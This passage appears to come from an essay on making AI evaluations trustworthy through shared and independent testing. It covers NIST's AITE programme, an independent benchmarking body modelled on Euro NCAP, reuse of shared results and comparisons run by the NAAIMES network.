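Time may be a harder problem than secrecy. Strontium atoms don't change, but developers may replace a model before the laboratories finish their report. The organiser can avoid much of the delay by preparing the protocol, the software and the draft report with the older models, so that only the runs and the analysis remain when a new model appears. The results would also remain partly useful after the model is replaced, because they describe the laboratories and the protocol. But each new model still needs its own check. In the example,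 the laboratories agreed to within a point on the older model, and C's fault appeared only with a model that wrote longer answers.

### Proposals for shared testing

NIST's AITE programme withholds test data from developers and supplies common scoring methods and measures. According to CDO Magazine, companies can submit models for testing, and organisations with private data can submit tasks and learn how leading models perform on them. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scoring every model the same way should make the results easier to compare. But if NIST does all the testing, no second laboratory can reveal a fault in its set-up. NIST could reduce this risk by having another institute test a few of the models on the same hidden tasks.

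A more ambitious idea is for an independent body to run the benchmarks developers now run on their own models, much as Euro NCAP crash-tests cars. Developers would no longer choose the settings behind their published scores, and everyone could compare models tested in the same way. A standard scaffold can hold back a model trained to work with its developer's own tools, but the body could report a second score with those tools, as ARC Prize does. The body would also need money from sources that don't depend on good results, and developers would have little reason to join if their rivals didn't. Like AITE, it would need a second laboratory to check its work.

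A cheaper approach is to share results so that fewer people have to repeat the tests. Rerunning the tests in the *Every Eval Ever* database would cost up to about $370,000, by an estimate that excludes agent tests and repeated runs. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who oversees the project, says that a reusable and trustworthy system would save people from running expensive evaluations "again and again". But reusing results would also spread any mistakes in them, and few results in the database have been independently checked. Evaluators could rerun the tests for a small random sample of the shared results each year and reuse the rest with more confidence.

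NAAIMES is probably best placed to organise a full comparison, since its members have run joint tests before and agree on much of the method. It published a first list of agreed practices in February 2026, five months before the best-practice document. But it has not yet published its guidance on agents, which a comparison would need most.

The members also have national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US institute will use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement science. National metrology institutes have interests too, and they manage them in key comparisons with rules that apply equally to the pilot laboratory and the other participants. Institutes that don't fully trust one another could still run a comparison together if they sealed their submissions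 and fixed the margin in advance.
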